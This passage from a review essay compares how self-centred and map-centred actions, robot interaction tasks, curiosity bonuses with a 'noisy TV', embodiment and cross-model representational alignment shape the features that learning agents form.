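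This is probably because a self-centred view shows that the food is straight ahead but not which way is north. An agent with map-centred actions therefore can't tell from the picture alone which move will bring it closer, and has to work out its heading from memory.

The two kinds of agent with self-centred vision allow an unusually well-controlled comparison, because they had the same world, view and number of actions. From any position, both sets of actions lead to the same five results, since each move also turns the agent to face the direction it moved. The sets differ only in which action produces which result.

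This difference should affect control-based methods in different ways. One-step empowerment is the same for both action sets, but an inverse model might need different features for each. Suppose the encoder receives the map, and the agent moves one square east. The change in position is enough to identify the action "east", but identifying "forward" also requires knowing which way the agent was facing before it moved. The encoder would therefore have to keep the heading for the action set that includes "forward", but could often omit it for the set that includes "east". Labash and colleagues trained their agents on reward, so they did not test this.

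They examined the features in one way, by training a linear readout on each layer of the network to predict whether the rival could see the food. The readout worked reliably for three of the four kinds of agent. Because the agent cannot control where the rival is looking, this test shows whether the network had found a fact that the reward depended on, but not whether the features matched what the agent could control.

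Networks learned to recognise whether the rival could see the food faster with map vision, but self-centred vision did better in the full task when the actions were also self-centred. When the researchers trained networks only to make this judgement from the opening picture, those with map vision passed 90% accuracy within four rounds of training, while those with self-centred vision had reached only about 83% after 20.

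### Robots that grasp, push and poke

An agent that can handle objects has access to facts that watching may not reveal, such as how soft they are. Pinto, Gandhi and colleagues (2016), in *The Curious Robot*, tested whether several kinds of interaction could train a useful visual representation. A robot with a gripper handled objects on a table, and one image network learned from four tasks at once:

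- **Grasping.** Predict from an image whether a grasp at a given angle will succeed.
- **Pushing.** Predict the start, end and height of a push from images taken before and after it. This is an inverse model.
- **Poking.** Predict from an image how the force on the robot's finger will rise as it presses the object, which depends on how soft the object is.
- **Comparing views.** Give similar features to images from the same interaction, which show one object in different positions.

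The researchers then tested how well the network learned to classify objects in three sets of photographs. It reached 35.4% on 25 kinds of household object, compared with 25.0% for a network that started from random weights and 29.6% for one that started as an autoencoder trained on all the robot's images. It also beat the autoencoder on the other two sets. A network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, did much better, at 62.5%.

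The comparison with the autoencoder suggests that the results of the robot's actions taught the network something that the pictures alone did not. To find out which interactions mattered, the researchers left out one task at a time:

| Task left out | Examples in the full data | Household objects | UW RGB-D | Caltech-256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | – | 35.4% | 69.3% | 31.7% |
| grasping | 40,287 | 30.9% | 63.2% | 26.3% |
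| pushing | 5,472 | 35.6% | 71.0% | 27.9% |
| poking | 1,372 | 34.2% | 68.4% | 28.9% |
| comparing views | 84,430 pairs | 32.4% | 71.1% | 29.7% |

Leaving out grasping lowered scores the most on all three sets. Pinto and colleagues conclude that grasping may be the most important task, but it also supplied 29 times as many examples as poking. Leaving out poking lowered scores by 1.6 percentage points on average, about 30% of the drop from leaving out grasping, which is surprisingly large for so few examples. The table gives only one score for each version, though, so some of the smaller differences may be due to chance.

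Leaving out pushing lowered one score and raised the other two. This makes sense because features that help to identify an action can be unhelpful for naming an object. The network needs an object's position to infer how the robot pushed it, while a classifier should recognise the object wherever it is.

This experiment varied the kinds of interaction used to train the network, but each change also removed data and a prediction task. Classification accuracy is an indirect measure. A direct test might check whether softness became harder to predict from the features when the robot stopped poking objects.

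### A television with a channel button

The television experiment in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* added an action that should change what an inverse model encodes. The agent explored a three-dimensional maze of nine rooms and earned a reward only for reaching the last one. It could move forward, look 15 degrees left or right, or do nothing.

Agents trained on that reward alone never found the goal. The researchers therefore added a curiosity bonus equal to a forward model's error in predicting the next features. They tried features from an inverse model and from a network with fixed random weights. With either kind, the agent typically learned to reach the goal every time.

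They then put a television in the maze and gave the agent a fifth action, which switched the television to a random channel. Learning became drastically slower with both kinds of feature, although some agents eventually reached the goal consistently.

Training an inverse model favors features that encode this television's channel, because the model can tell a channel change from doing nothing only if the features change too. If any channel can follow any other, each one needs its own code. The forward model then can't predict the next code. With 16 equally likely channels, every press would produce 4 bits of surprise, so the agent could keep earning the bonus by pressing the button. *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) cites the experiment as evidence that curiosity based on an inverse model can fail when the agent has a remote control.

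But the researchers measured rewards and did not check what the features contained. Learning also slowed down with random features, which can represent the television whether or not the agent controls it. The slowdown alone therefore doesn't show that the button changed the inverse model's features. A television that changes channel at random by itself would be a useful comparison. An ideal inverse model's features would leave it out, so the agent using them should learn about as fast as before, while the agent with random features could still be distracted.

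### Features learned by acting

In *Learning sparse and meaningful representations through embodiment*, Clay, König and colleagues (2021) studied the representations of an agent that learned from camera images in a three-dimensional world with very rare rewards. Without labels, the agent formed stable representations of meaningful things such as doors. Its network encoded information relevant to its actions sparsely, with only a few units active at a time. According to Numenta's summary of a talk about the work, *Viviane Clay on Sparse and Meaningful Representations Through Embodiment* (2020), the training did not explicitly enforce this sparsity.

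The agent played Obstacle Tower, a platform game. *Learning Semantically Meaningful Representations Through Embodiment*, a page that accompanies the research, explains that the agent needs keys to open some doors from level 5 and has to push boxes into place to open others from level 10. The agent shown there reached level 8 on average, so it would have had far more practice with doors than with box puzzles.

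It is difficult to tell how much the agent's actions contributed to its representation of doors, because doors are also prominent in the pictures and the agent makes progress towards reward by getting through them. A network trained on the same pictures without acting would be a useful comparison, but it would also need a different training objective. Varying the action space would require a second agent, for example one that encounters the same doors but never needs to open them.

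Weiller and colleagues describe a related experiment in which some rats actively explored an environment while others were carried on the same kind of journey. Both groups saw similar things, but the active rats' place fields contained more information about their position. This is evidence that acting can affect a representation, although the experiment compared moving with being carried, not two different sets of actions.

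### Similar representations from different training

Milano and Nolfi (2026), in *Alignment among Language, Vision and Action Representations*, found considerable overlap between the representations of a network trained to act and those learned from text alone. If acting shaped representations very strongly, the two might have been quite different. They trained the network to follow instructions such as "pick up the blue key" in a small grid world by imitating 10,000 demonstrations from a program that could already do this. The network had six actions and learned the meanings of the words entirely through this training.

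The researchers compared how different models represented the same 108 instructions. For each instruction, they found the 15 others with the most similar representations in each model, then calculated what share of these neighbours two models had in common. The action network shared 68–70% of its neighbours with three large language models (Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek) and 66% with BLIP, a model trained on images and text. Random vectors gave 13%. The three language models shared 83–93% with one another.

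Not every model agreed so well. The overlap was only 35% with BERT, an older language model, and 31% with CLIP, another model of images and text. The agreement with the three large language models was also fairly coarse, as comparing fewer neighbours shows:

| Neighbours compared | Average overlap with the three large language models | Expected if both models choose at random from the same 21 instructions |
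|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 5 | 25% | 24% |
| 10 | 47% | 48% |
| 15 | 69% | 71% |

The simple calculation in the last column closely matches the results, so the models may agree on broad groups of instructions but not on which members of a group are most alike. The instructions form natural groups of about this size, since each shares its verb phrase with 17 others and its colour with another 17.

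Milano and Nolfi interpret the overlap as evidence that language, vision and action lead to partly shared ways of organising meaning. This is a fair challenge to the idea that learning through action produces a completely different kind of representation. They acknowledge that their instructions were simple, that they used a single, simplified environment, and that similar geometry does not prove that two representations work the same way.

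Their result has little bearing on how the choice of actions affects features, because the network had the same six actions throughout. They also compared representations of instructions, not of the room. Going to a red ball is the same goal for an agent that turns and for one that moves in fixed directions, so representations of instructions may be the least likely to depend on the action space. Two such agents could represent the instruction identically but their own orientation differently.

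### When agents can differ and still cooperate

Even if agents with different bodies and actions learn different representations, the differences may be harmless. *On Representational Alignment among Embodied Agents* (Mastrogiovanni, 2026) analyses how much two such agents have to agree to work together.

In the main example, an object moves towards a point where two agents must act on it. Suppose that at 2 seconds, agent A estimates that the object is 6 metres away from the point and moving at 2 metres per second. At 3 seconds, agent B estimates that it will arrive in 2 more seconds. Their representations have different forms, but both imply that the object will arrive at 5 seconds. If it arrives at 7 seconds, the agents agree but are both 2 seconds too early.

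The agents' shared error is harmless if they only have to act at the same moment. If they have to act when the object arrives, they need one more measurement. For instance, agent A might see the object pass a landmark at 4 seconds and know that it always arrives 3 seconds later. This shows that A's estimate is off by 2 seconds, and because the two estimates agree, B's is too.

Mastrogiovanni generalises this with a theorem. Near a given pair of representations, some errors can affect the task even though the agents cannot detect them by comparing notes. The agents need at least as many extra measurements as there are independent errors of this kind. In the example, there are none for acting together and one for acting on time.

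The analysis allows agents to have different bodies, sensors and actions, but it varies only the task and doesn't train agents or measure learned features. Actions could therefore still have a large effect on representations. A robot that turns and a robot that moves in fixed directions might encode a room differently and still carry a table through it together, as long as they agree on the things that affect where the table goes.
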